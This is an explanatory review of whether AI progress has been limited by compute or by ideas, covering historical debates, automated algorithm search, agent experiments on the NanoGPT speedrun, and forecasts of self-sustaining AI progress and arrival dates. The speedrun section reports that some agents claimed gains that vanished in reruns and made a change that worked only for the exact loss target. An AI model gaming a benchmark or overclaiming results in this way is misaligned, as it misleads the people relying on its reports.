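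The compute needed to learn Go kept falling. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that learned by self-play with about a fiftieth of the compute of comparable systems. One of those systems, ELF OpenGo, had trained on thousands of graphics chips for two weeks. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 chips. On chips a tenth as fast, KataGo's training would have taken about six months, so a small laboratory could probably have afforded it several years before AlphaGo.

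That laboratory would have lacked the method. Wu started with AlphaZero's method, so he already knew that self-play would work, and looked for ways to use less compute. Some of these may not apply to other problems. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) credits KataGo with showing how far the compute needed could fall, but notes that the best way to divide compute between playing more games and analysing more positions may differ between Go and chess.

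### Reasoning models

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results, was decades old when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. By 2022 researchers also had chain-of-thought prompting, and OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT. Besiroglu argued that for most of those decades researchers lacked a language model with enough knowledge to benefit from reinforcement learning. A model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no rewards to learn from.

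The base model therefore came late, and the method for using it came even later. GPT-4 was available in March 2023, 18 months before o1, the first reasoning model. A better base model probably didn't make the difference, since o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. The delay was short compared with the decades between backpropagation and AlexNet, and researchers probably spent some of it running experiments and building problems whose answers a computer could check.

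Later models suggest that compute was less of an obstacle than it seemed. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, so a developer who knew in 2020 everything that OpenAI knew in 2025 might have been able to build a reasoning model with GPT-3's compute. This assumes that OpenAI did not distil gpt-oss-20b from larger models, which the 2020 developer would also have had to train.

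### Raw power or missing ideas

Researchers were arguing about these causes long before any of the four breakthroughs. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, thought that AI was disappointing mainly because computers were about a million times too slow. He estimated that the human visual system applies 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image, and handles ten images a second. The PDP-10, the computer he used, needed 160 seconds for one such operation on an image of a million pixels:

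1,000 operations × 10 images per second × 160 seconds = 1.6 million

A PDP-10 would therefore have to be 1.6 million times as fast to keep up with a person. Moravec compared AI to early aviation. Flying is extremely difficult with a weak engine, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. He believed researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and were wasting their effort looking for ones that needed less computation and might not exist.

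McCarthy replied within weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he calls the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false" and doubts that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the power. He also proposes a test. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a program that could see, but very slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one image in 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

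This is a good test, and nobody in 1976 could have passed it. But it measures the compute needed to run a program, and vision turned out to need far more compute for training. AlexNet recognises a photograph with roughly a billion operations. At about a million instructions a second, a PDP-10 with enough memory could have done this within hours, but training AlexNet would have taken it at least 16,000 years. McCarthy was right that a 1976 computer could have recognised a photograph with the right program, but researchers needed vastly more computing power to get that program, as Moravec argued.

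Moravec hoped that designers could close the million-fold gap in computing power in a decade by connecting many processors. At the speed of Moore's law, closing it would have taken 40 years, until 2016, close to the dates of AlexNet and AlphaGo. The match is partly luck, because his million was the shortfall for running a visual system, not training one. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he still argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

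McCarthy also held to his view. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He expected people to build chess programs that matched human players with far less computation, once they understood better how people play. Hippke's experiment shows that the saving was possible, but it came from better ways to search, not from a better understanding of human play. Stockfish 8 examines fewer positions per move than Deep Blue did, but still tens of thousands, which no human does.

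Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* offers a possible compromise. He writes that the view that computers are fast enough and lack only concepts "can seem plausible for reasoning" but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. Chess and image recognition fit this division well, but reasoning models don't, because they arrived only after developers had trained some of the largest networks ever built. McCarthy could say this again shows how little people understand reasoning, and the fall in compute since then gives him some support.

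### The bitter lesson and two replies

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, put Moravec's point in a form that many AI researchers now accept. He argues that researchers plan as if their compute will stay constant, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use the growing supply of compute overtakes them. He names two such kinds of method, search and learning.

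Sutton's examples include chess, Go, vision and a 1970s speech recognition contest run by the US defence research agency. Some entrants programmed in what linguists knew about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models with much more computation, and these won. Sutton's lesson is mostly about which ideas to look for. He doesn't claim that compute is enough by itself, since researchers still had to find a way to use it.

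Image recognition and Go clearly support Sutton's view that building in human knowledge is a dead end, but chess supports it only over several decades. For about twenty years after 1997, the best chess programs improved through rules that people wrote for judging positions and skipping moves. Those rules improved play about as much as ten years of hardware progress did. Then AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing itself, beat Stockfish 8 in 2017, and Stockfish later added a neural network of its own. A forecaster in 2000 who expected built-in knowledge to stop helping would have been wrong for most of the next two decades.

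The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that people still put their intelligence into AI systems, but in different places. Convolutional networks succeeded in vision because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also design the rest of the network, choose how to train it and label millions of examples. Brooks thinks a fair comparison has to include everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. He points out that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, while a brain uses 20.

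Some of the evidence supports Brooks. When Karpathy replaced the 1989 network with a small Transformer for images, which has less knowledge of pictures built in, the Transformer did worse at the same size and compute. Transformers caught up with convolutional networks only when researchers trained them on far more images. Wu found that techniques specific to Go made KataGo still more efficient, which he takes as a sign that purely general methods waste compute. Human knowledge can therefore replace some compute and data, and it is most useful when those are scarce. Sutton would answer that they don't stay scarce for long.

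A system can also be specialised without much built-in knowledge. KataGo can only play Go, but it learned from its own games. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes this distinction, accepting Sutton's lesson while arguing for systems that focus on particular tasks.

Hooker questions whether the winning methods were better. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers wrote programs that applied logical rules to stored facts. The programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited this approach and made neural networks awkward to build. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a related explanation, that rule-based methods dominated because computation was scarce.

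Once graphics chips became standard, they favored neural networks, particularly the kinds that run well on them. Capsule networks, designed to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so few people will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips designed for Transformers may now be holding back diffusion, a rival way of generating text.

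If Hooker is right, some of the compute a method needs reflects how poorly it fits the chips. Image recognition is her best example, because neural networks did not succeed at it until they could run on GPUs, which the video game industry had paid for. Chess is a weaker example. IBM built special chips for Deep Blue for the prestige of beating the world champion, but better programs later ran on ordinary processors.

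### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All these reruns begin with a solved problem. A reader of *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* commented that once people know one way to solve a problem, they are good at finding faster ways, and have been since the Industrial Revolution. At the extreme, anyone who copies AlexNet's trained parameters needs no training compute. Stockfish 8 on an old computer, KataGo on 30 chips and the 44-fold saving on AlexNet show how little compute a solution can need, but not how much people would have needed to find it. Nobody has added up that amount for these cases.

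Researchers in 1989 already had the right method for vision, but not the evidence that it would scale. They had to choose among many approaches without knowing, as we do now, which would win. LeCun's result on a few thousand small images gave little reason to expect that the same design would work on photographs, and getting stronger evidence took compute.

The cases are also unlikely to be typical. Grace warns that people notice problems where progress has been unusually fast, and that progress is easier to see when a score measures it. Chess, Go and ImageNet all have clear scores, and all are famous because computers succeeded at them. SAT solvers show how much the choice of problems can matter. In competitions from 2007 to 2011, they improved by 5–15% a year. On one problem from a set that a researcher chose afterwards to illustrate fast progress, the solving time fell from 1,805 seconds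 in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. The periods differ and some of the gain may come from faster computers, but the choice of problems probably explains much of the contrast.

Nobody can list the good ideas that people abandoned because suitable hardware was never built. Hooker admits that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may be a lost opportunity or just a worse design.

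Logic is a rare case where hardware played no part, since each advance needed only pen and paper. In *AI will be simple*, McCarthy imagines that AI takes 200 years and that someone then writes a textbook explaining how it works. He says the hardest part to write would be the explanation of why nobody thought of it 200 years earlier. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole worked out about 150 years later. Boole in turn missed predicate logic, which can also express "all" and "some".

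## What changes when AI systems do the inventing?

Leibniz and Boole made their discoveries without any compute, but a computer that searches for a new method uses compute on every idea it tries. We can therefore count the FLOP used to invent the method and compare it directly with the FLOP needed to train a system with it. People still have to design the search, and this count leaves out their work.

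### Searching for a learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes its parameters after seeing the results of its actions. Researchers have usually written these rules as equations, after much trial and error. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their article in *Nature*, describes how a search at Google DeepMind found a rule automatically.

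The researchers replaced the equations with a neural network, the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the error that the agent learns to reduce. Its parameters start out random, so at first the rule is useless. Hundreds of agents, each in its own game, learn by this shared rule. The system measures how well they do and calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents learn better. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. During the search, these came to signal useful things, such as large rewards coming soon.

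The search produced one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games, and a stronger one, Disco103, from a larger and more varied set. Disco103 matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks and also worked in games the search had not used.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, an independent attempt at a much smaller search, gives the compute for Disco103 as 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. Each core can do about 6 × 10^13 FLOP a second at full rated speed, so the search used at most:

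2,048 cores × 216,000 s × 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a twelfth of GPT-3's training compute. Even if the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, it would still be more compute than most of the inventions in Barnett's catalogue took.

Using the rule is much cheaper than finding it. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each of its 57 games, or 34.2 billion steps in all, and a new agent trains for 200 million:

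34.2 billion / 200 million ≈ 170

The search therefore took about as much experience as training 170 agents, if both figures count steps in the same way. The ratio in FLOP could be higher, because the search also has to work backwards through the agents' learning, or lower, because the new agents can be larger than those in the search. By Cotra's estimates, evolving the human brain took 10^17 times as much computation as one person's learning. DeepMind's ratio is much smaller partly because the researchers supplied the agents' design, the games and the search method, so the search only had to find the update rule.

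The 60 hours also leave out earlier human work. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already found a rule by searching on toy problems, and agents trained with it played Atari games passably. To scale up this search, the team had to develop several ways to fit the calculation on its chips.

With less compute, the search gives weaker results. Gaspard used 616 hours of graphics-chip time and sixteen artificial games generated by random neural networks. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better on all 26 test games than agents trained with its untrained starting point. But DQN, the older DeepMind method, beat it on most of them, including all six designed by people. Gaspard also used smaller agents and simpler inputs than DeepMind did, so compute may not be the only reason for the difference.

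The compute needed for a search depends mostly on the compute needed to test each candidate. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), which describes a search by a population of competing methods, reports that a complete run takes tens of GPU-hours for predicting how long people will watch a video, hundreds for reinforcement learning rules, and thousands for language model pretraining, where testing a method requires pretraining a model with it. New ideas can also reduce the compute a search needs. *Model-Based Meta-Learning for Algorithm Discovery* replaces the games used in the search with neural networks that have learned to imitate them, and matches the results of an ordinary search with a fraction of the compute.

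A rule found this way comes without an explanation of why it works. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, had to run experiments on one such rule, Disco103, to learn how it uses its memory of past updates. On a simple catching game, Disco103 still worked when Luo multiplied or divided the rewards by up to 1,000, but it no longer worked with the smaller rewards when Luo reset its memory after every update. Some of the effort of invention may therefore come after the discovery, when people try to understand what the computer has found.

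### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

DeepMind's search could only vary the numbers inside one network. An AI agent built on a language model can propose any change to a program, write the code and test it. It uses compute both to run the model and to run its experiments.

In July 2026 METR measured both parts on the NanoGPT speedrun and compared the agents with people. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent is better value only below that budget. The comparison uses METR's estimate that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% cut in training time.

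METR had six models try to improve on the speedrun's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The gains claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, which gives those models a horizon of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Typical human contributors have gained about as much with one or two records.

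The horizons depend heavily on what people's work costs, which METR knows only roughly:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks this is partly because the agents always had 32 chips available and used them wastefully. Experiments were also most of the cost in *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates practice problems in algorithm discovery. Running language models cost about $1,600, while the experiments took 35,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $70,000 at $2 an hour.

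Unlike the agents, people in the speedrun spent more on labor than on compute. The two contributors METR interviewed spent about $300 on compute and about $3,600 worth of their own time on each record. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents mostly tried many small variations. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, most of them with different settings for the same few features.

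The agents tended to find the improvements within their reach early and then gain little from further spending. METR expects that a more efficient set-up would have made these gains cheaper but not much larger. The newer models, however, kept improving for longer, even after thousands of dollars of spending.

Some of the gains were of little use to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, a trick that works only for that exact target. The maintainer's favourite change came from GPT-5.5, which timed the steps of training, found that loading the data was slow and rewrote that code.

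METR's test may understate what agents can do, because record 78 already included improvements that other agents had found and the test didn't cover people working with agents. It also provides little evidence about larger ideas. Epoch AI tested these in October 2026 by having two models try to match a training method that people had invented. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

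### Agents inside OpenAI

The speedrun is one small program with a clear score, and most research is broader and harder to score. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

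Success varies more with the type of task than with its length. The success rates below for technical questions and for building training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian technology press report on OpenAI's figures.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
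| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The same pattern holds in broader categories, with agents most reliable at monitoring and explaining and least reliable at building things that must work within a large system. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

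OpenAI asked its researchers who had the ideas, because none of these figures measures that. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

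Even if people still have most of the ideas, compute accounts for a growing part of the work. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October at list prices. That is twice the cost of eight hours of work at METR's assumed wage, although OpenAI presumably pays less than list price and its researchers probably earn more than that wage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), compute could become a more important constraint on research as other constraints ease.

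### When would progress sustain itself?

If AI systems do research, better AI produces more research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even full automation of research isn't enough to cause one if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

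They express the condition as a product of three numbers:

r × a × b > 1

- r is the returns to research.
- a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- b is the number of points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

They set r to 1 because estimates suggest that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set b to 6.5, the number of points the index has gained for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, assuming that better methods help as much as more compute does. The product of a, b and r is then above 1 if a is above 1/6.5, meaning that each new point on the index makes the company's research effort more than about 15% larger.

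To estimate what a has been, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI did little for engineers' productivity at the start of that period. By the end, Anthropic's engineers said that it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this is:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

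The product is then a little under 0.6. Suppose better methods raise efficiency by 10%. The index rises by about 0.6 points, which adds about 5% to research effort. But with r at 1, the company needs 10% more effort to keep the same pace, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress would slow unless the company also hired more people or bought more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is rough. The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and putting 2-fold into the same formula gives about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that making people more productive adds less to research than it seems to, because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

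But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the current figure may be higher. Each new model seems to help researchers more than the last one did, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for agents suggests that they have become much more valuable. The required 15% is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. Putting other estimates of r into the formula gives:

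| Returns to research (r) | Increase in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.2 | 13% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

All four values are within the range of published estimates. If r is 1.9, the highest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, 9% would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating a from spending. Improving AI researchers by one index point is worth roughly as much as running 15–30% more of them. The effect on total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. At 30%, that share would have to be just over half for a to reach the required 15%. At 15%, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers wouldn't quite be enough. The 15–30% range comes from combining two older studies, and no company has published its budget share.

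An acceleration could also start and then stop. If training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, it can save at most half of the total, however good it gets. Improvements that make better use of chips have a similar limit, because a program that already runs at 50% of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast.

AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Agents do best on tasks where a computer can check the result quickly, as in the speedrun, and many valuable jobs don't allow that. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one.

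The condition leaves out the extra revenue a company earns from better AI, which it can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop is already running, so AI progress could accelerate even if research alone didn't sustain the acceleration. They concentrate on the research loop because building data centres and earning revenue take longer.

### Would data run out?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for Forethought that AI could sustain its own progress even with a fixed stock of chips. If AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort, the product of a and b is 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1, which is the condition Chan and colleagues give.

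METR's results are some evidence against Eth and Davidson's argument, at least for 2026 models. Several thousand dollars of extra agent time improved the speedrun result very little, so doubling the number of agents is not the same as doubling the research effort. If an agent lacks an idea, running twice as many copies won't necessarily produce it. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute that runs agents as a separate feedback loop, and infer from METR's results that this loop is currently weak. Eth and Davidson's argument applies to later systems that can do everything a human researcher can, and METR didn't test any of those.

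Critics also doubt that a company would have enough data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage would slow an acceleration without stopping it. AI systems currently need far more examples than people do, and nobody has millions of recordings of every job. But Forethought expects automated researchers to invent learning methods that need fewer examples, and such methods tend to work on many kinds of problem. The AlphaZero method, for example, can learn both chess and Go, although a network it has trained on chess can't play Go. Disco103's success in unfamiliar games is a small example of a learning method that carries over to new problems.

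Research doesn't need ever more data in the way it needs ever more compute, because better algorithms get the same performance from less of both and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Forethought takes the quality of data more seriously. The methods developers have used so far, such as filtering text and paying experts, all rely on skills people already have. Once AI systems are better than the best people, they will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought compares this to a fixed handicap, where every step takes 50% longer but each can still be faster than the one before.

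A similar problem arises when AI systems invent new techniques. Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it, but a technique an AI has just invented has no such literature. AI systems could match people at research with familiar methods and then fall behind when they switch to their own. They could write their own training material, but that uses compute. Forethought would be surprised if the data problems together more than doubled the length of the acceleration.

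This conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same size. If better data explains much of the past rise in efficiency, and improvements in data are running out, every estimate of r has been too high. At small scale, better data had a larger effect than better recipes between 2019 and 2025. Forethought replies that data in many areas is already close to the best that people can produce, and that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. It also accepts that missing data could delay the point at which AI can do the research, since few records exist of how good researchers decide what to try.

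### Would better algorithms need bigger runs?

Forethought is much more worried about improvements that help mainly in large training runs. For example, it says algorithmic progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r, lowering an estimate of 1.2 to 0.6. Forethought says this "could very plausibly block" an acceleration, and counts it as a shortage of compute, not data.

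Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen in an appendix. They contrast the usual measure, effective compute (algorithmic efficiency, A, times training compute, T), with an extreme case in which capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000. If the company later gets 1,000 units of compute, C rises to 1,000,000 because the company can now make full use of the better algorithm. AI systems could therefore improve algorithms greatly without raising C much until more compute is available. Real progress is probably somewhere between the two models, but nobody knows where.

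The same appendix gives a reason for optimism about small runs. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for others. We also shouldn't expect them to have found many methods that only help at a scale nobody can afford, because they couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

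The evidence from machine search is mixed. Disco103 worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents used in the search, so a search with small agents can find something useful at larger scale. But Oh and colleagues also found better rules when the search used more games and more experience, which takes more compute.

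## What does each measure imply about when advanced AI arrives?

A forecaster who thinks AI progress is limited mainly by compute can extrapolate a trend, while one who thinks it depends on a new idea has to guess how often such ideas appear. The two can therefore reason very differently from the same facts.

Suppose that some advanced AI system would take 10^29 FLOP to train with today's methods, and that the largest training runs use 10^26. The gap is a factor of 1,000. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, developers close the gap in:

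years = ln 1,000 / ln g

If training compute grows 4-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the wait is about 2.8 years.

Now suppose that developers already have enough compute but lack one idea, and that researchers have a 10% chance of finding it in any year. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is 0.9^t, which reaches one half when:

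t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

Growth in compute does not appear in this formula, and neither does the compute the system needs.

| Illustrative assumption | Wait if the system needs 10^29 FLOP | Wait if it needs 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4-fold a year | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| Compute grows 4-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Both grow 1.5-fold | 8.5 years | 11.4 years |
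| One missing idea, 10% chance a year | 6.6 years (median) | 6.6 years (median) |

The median for the missing idea is much less informative than the other figures, because researchers have a 10% chance of finding the idea in the first year and a 10% chance of still looking for it after 22 years. Time without success also doesn't change the forecast of the remaining wait, so after five years of failure the median is still another 6.6 years away.

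A real system may need both the compute and the idea. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, developers have enough after 2.8 years, and the median arrival time stays at 6.6 years because the idea will probably take longer. If compute and efficiency each grow only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and developers have enough after 8.5 years. There is a 59% chance that somebody finds the idea before then, so the median arrival time becomes 8.5 years. The 10% annual chance of finding the idea may also depend on compute, since researchers have to test their ideas. If a slowdown halved that chance, the median wait for the idea would be about 13.5 years.

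### Extrapolating training compute

The Direct Approach, Epoch AI's model for forecasting transformative AI, relies almost entirely on trends in compute and efficiency. Its compute requirement comes from a scaling law for language models, unlike those in Cotra's lifetime and evolution estimates. Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu, who devised it, imagine a judge trying to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote a text. The lower the model's loss, the more text the judge has to read to tell. If the judge still can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model can probably do scientific work, which they think would be transformative.

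The arithmetic goes roughly like this. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Epoch AI's staff guessed that a person needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge, so the model has to fool a perfect judge for about 105 tokens. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. Each token supplies, on average, as many units as the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. The excess therefore has to be below:

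2.2 / 105 ≈ 0.021

Under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, this takes about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Doubling the length of the text requires halving the excess loss, which takes about 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also derives this figure for halving the loss. Epoch AI's 80% range for the length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which corresponds to a range of about 13 orders of magnitude in compute.

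Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to produce good reasoning that take less compute than imitating what people write. It therefore moves each estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10^32 becomes 10^30. The model includes no other adjustment for a fundamentally better method. It assumes that ordinary improvements follow a steady trend that flattens near a ceiling, and that spending on the largest training run grows faster than the economy only until it reaches a limit of between 0.01% and 1.5% of world output.

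In Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, the median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 that rises slowly to 85% by 2050. Effective compute grows fastest in the 2020s, so if that growth isn't enough, the wait could be long. The results depend heavily on the growth assumptions. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, an earlier version of the model had a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI later raised its assumptions about growth in spending and algorithmic progress, among other changes. It warns that the output is an extrapolation and not its staff's overall view.

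### Why compute might take decades

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also thinks compute is essential but expects AI to need far more of it. He gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance that it happens within 10.

He starts from revenue, because no benchmark measures the ability to do every remote job. He estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But its annualized revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

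Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If revenue takes a year to double now, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the seventh takes 8.5. All seven take about 26 years, compared with 7 if growth stayed constant. If the growth rate falls by only 20% each time, they take about 15. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

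He also considers the compute needed to run AI systems, which forecasts based on training leave out. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the longer tasks that AI agents do. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do well. He therefore thinks that automating all remote work will at first take about as much computation as people use. If chips keep improving at the present rate for 20 years and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, they would provide:

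3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × $10^13 / (3.2 × 10^7 s) ≈ 10^26 FLOP/s

That is about ten times the estimated capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a two-thousandth of that capacity. Matching all human brains may be too high a standard, though, because only some people do remote work, and they do it for about a quarter of the week. Chips could match the computation behind remote work several years earlier.

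Erdil doubts that automated research would remove these limits. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that progress also depends on experiments, data and ideas that work only in large runs. He concedes that these arguments "are not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

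### Waiting for one idea

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) makes the opposite forecast about compute. He thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers make up for its absence with enormous training runs and a lot of engineering. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet people with essentially the same brain went from hunting on the savannah to building rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

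He guesses that an AI using such an algorithm would reach human level with about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of GPT-3's. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. This could take up to two years or happen within a single training run. He expects superintelligence "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025.

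Byrnes expects advanced AI to arrive suddenly because of how he thinks the new method would learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, and nobody outside the field would pay much attention until it could do something that language models couldn't. By then, Byrnes argues, its developers would have done nearly all the work, so people tracking benchmarks would see no warning.

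Byrnes argues that the method could remain undiscovered even with so much money at stake, because a problem can be hard to solve even if the solution turns out to be simple. He accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives examples of simple inventions that people could have made much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize.

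According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since solved it with Claude, producing a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. This fits Byrnes's point that a valuable problem can stay open for a very long time, and that the first solution can be much longer than it needs to be. But Byrnes had expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines, and one helped find this proof. If they can help solve problems this hard, they might also help find the missing algorithm, and then his date would depend on the compute behind language models after all.

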